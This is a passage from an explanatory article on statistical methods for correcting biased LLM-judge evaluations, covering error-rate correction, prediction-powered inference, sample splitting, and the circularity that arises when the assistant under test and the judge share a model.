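Fiedler found a more extreme case among published test questions. Gemma 3 12B answered biology questions correctly 4.8 points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a Mistral judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with a single set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points. With separate error rates for each model, the estimate was close to zero, but its interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma because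 the judge could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every error.

Studies that compare people with AI can easily end up applying the same judge error rates to both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether reviewers had made similar comments, and corrected its verdicts using error rates measured on pairs that involved AI reviews. The paper describes using the same rates for pairs of human reviews as "plausible but untested".

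Too few labels can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to decide whether items recommended by AI systems were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated the judge's specificity from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

### A few human labels and many judge scores

The error rates have to come from human reference labels, which are verdicts by qualified people who worked independently of the judge. Labels are expensive, so it matters how much each one improves precision. In the earlier example of unequal errors, suppose experts label 200 randomly chosen reports in each group while the judge scores an unlimited number.

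| Method | 95% margin of error for the gap between groups |
|---|---|
| Use the 200 human labels per group and ignore the judge | ±9.8 points |
| Correct the judge's pass rates with the formula above | ±17 points |
| Combine labels and scores by prediction-powered inference | ±8.3 points |

The formula does worse than ignoring the judge, because small errors in the estimated specificity have a large effect on the result. Scoring more reports wouldn't help, because extra automated verdicts can't remove the uncertainty from having few human ones, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

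Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in the choice of sample:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (judge's average on all work − judge's average in the sample)

Suppose experts call 54 per cent of the sampled reports good, and the judge passes 81 per cent of the sample but 78 per cent of all the reports. The sample was probably a little better than the whole, and with λ set to 1, the estimate falls to 51 per cent. PPI++, a refinement, sets λ from the data, so a poor judge has less influence. For the assisted reports in this example, the best λ would be about 0.5 and the estimate about 52 per cent.

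The gain depends on how accurate the judge is. In the table, the judge's scores narrow the margin about as much as 76 extra human labels in each group would. If the judge rejected 90 per cent of bad work in both groups, the margin would shrink to ±5.0 points, which would otherwise take about 775 labels per group.

Each group needs its own labels, and researchers have to choose the sample without regard to the results. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling plan. An analyst who keeps collecting labels until the gap looks convincing breaks that assumption. The method also doesn't fully correct for a very poor judge. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true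 difference of 4.8.

Design-based supervised learning, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), applies a similar idea to regression, which can compare plan scores while adjusting for other facts such as a project's size. Experts label documents chosen at random with known probabilities. If they label one document in ten, the method counts each judging error they find ten times, to represent the errors in the documents they didn't read. Across 18 classification tasks, the estimates had little bias, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The method requires accurate expert labels and a full set of documents from the start, which suits the company's old logs. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses the case where the experts' labels are inaccurate.

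The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) models the judge's errors and the research question together. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes a regression in which one coefficient can represent the difference between human and LLM graders. For the market reports, it could look like this:

score = a + b × (LLM judge) + c × (AI-assisted) + d × (LLM judge and AI-assisted)

The terms in brackets are 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise. If human editors score assisted reports 0.3 points higher and the LLM judge scores them 0.5 points higher, c is 0.3 and d is 0.2. The coefficient b captures the judge's general strictness, which is harmless, and d captures the differential error. The method gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient, and the range for d will be wide if there are few human scores. *Skewed Score*, the paper behind the framework, explains that researchers can also include properties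 of the text, such as its length, which may show where a disagreement comes from.

A nonzero d means only that people and the model disagree. The researchers choose to treat the people as correct, and the other methods depend on the same choice. If the editors recognise AI-written prose and mark it down, a correction based on their labels will carry their prejudice into every score. The labellers therefore need at least as much blinding as the judge. They also shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, which the labelling form in the recommender study displayed.

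The labelled work also has to resemble the rest of the work being judged. When Crayton checked a sample with many difficult cases, only 67 per cent of the scorer's flags for the neutral prompt agreed with the reference, against 96 per cent in the balanced sample. Difficult cases help find a judge's weaknesses but give misleading error rates for ordinary work. Checking whether a judge errs equally across conditions also takes many labels. Crayton calculates that detecting a 10-point difference in the rate of wrongly flagged responses would take about 292 acceptable responses in each condition.

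### Rubrics drawn from the same data

Human labels can confirm that a judge applies its rubric correctly, but they can't show whether the rubric rewards a coincidence in the logs it was based on.

Sample splitting guards against this. The company divides its logs at random, writes the rubric from one part, and tests it only on the other. A search through twenty unrelated features will probably turn up a false pattern, but that pattern has a 5 per cent chance of also passing on fresh logs. Logs from the same developer should stay in the same part, because a personal habit that appears in both would look like a confirmed pattern.

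*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains why randomised trials need to split their data too. Suppose researchers read all forty market reports and derive their scoring categories from the differences they see. A different random assignment would have produced different reports and perhaps different categories. One analyst's score would then depend partly on which other analysts received the assistant, which violates a basic assumption of the usual analysis.

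Researchers can now use language models to generate the categories. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) uses a model to describe systematic differences between two groups of documents, then tests those descriptions on separate documents. It also uses human labelling to confirm that the groups differ as described. The separate test is more necessary when a model does the search, because it can produce plausible descriptions very quickly.

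The main drawback of splitting the logs is lost precision. The company lost little precision by setting aside 40 of the 200 logs, but using half of them to write the rubric would raise the smallest gap that reaches a t of 2 from 0.28 to 0.40 points. Using only 50 logs would raise it only to 0.33, but a rubric based on fewer logs may be worse. If experienced engineers can write the rubric without reading the logs, the company doesn't have to split them.

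Testing a pattern on the second half of the logs rules out coincidences but not confounding. If able developers write more checks and also ship more often, checks and shipping will be correlated in both halves.

### When the assistant and the judge share a model

Suppose the analysts ask their assistant to criticise and revise each draft until it finds no more faults. If the same model then judges the reports, it can favour the assisted ones even with every label hidden, because they have already been revised to meet its standards.

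Researchers who evaluate search engines have measured this kind of circularity. For *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), Dietz, Zendel and colleagues used an LLM judge called Umbrela to reorder the search results of the systems entered in a 2024 competition. Human assessors found that this improved the results. But when Umbrela also scored the reordered results, it disagreed with the human assessors about which of two systems was better in 18 per cent of pairs, more than twice as often as before the reordering. Umbrela gave twelve systems scores above 0.95 out of 1, while human assessors gave them scores between 0.68 and 0.72.

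So the improvement was real, but the judge could no longer measure it. With the market reports, too, the assistant's criticism may help the analysts, but a judge built on the same model may still greatly overstate how much.

Dietz and colleagues recommend reserving a model for evaluation and keeping it out of the systems under test. For the market reports, that means choosing a judge from a different model family than the assistant and asking the analysts which other tools they used. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out that models from different families share training text and that developers can train a system to satisfy a whole panel of judges, so these steps may not be enough.

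A judge doesn't always favour a system that shares its origin. In the recommender study, the judge came from the same company as one of the four systems, and on one catalogue it was slightly stricter with that system than with the others. The comparison used only 14 labelled items, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to measure the bias rather than assume its direction.

Measuring it requires human labels from both groups, and old labels aren't enough. Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that agreement between a judge and human assessors holds only for the kinds of systems they compared, so researchers have to check it again as systems adopt the judge's methods. If the analysts switch to an assistant that uses a model like the judge to revise its drafts, the researchers need new blind labels for the new reports.
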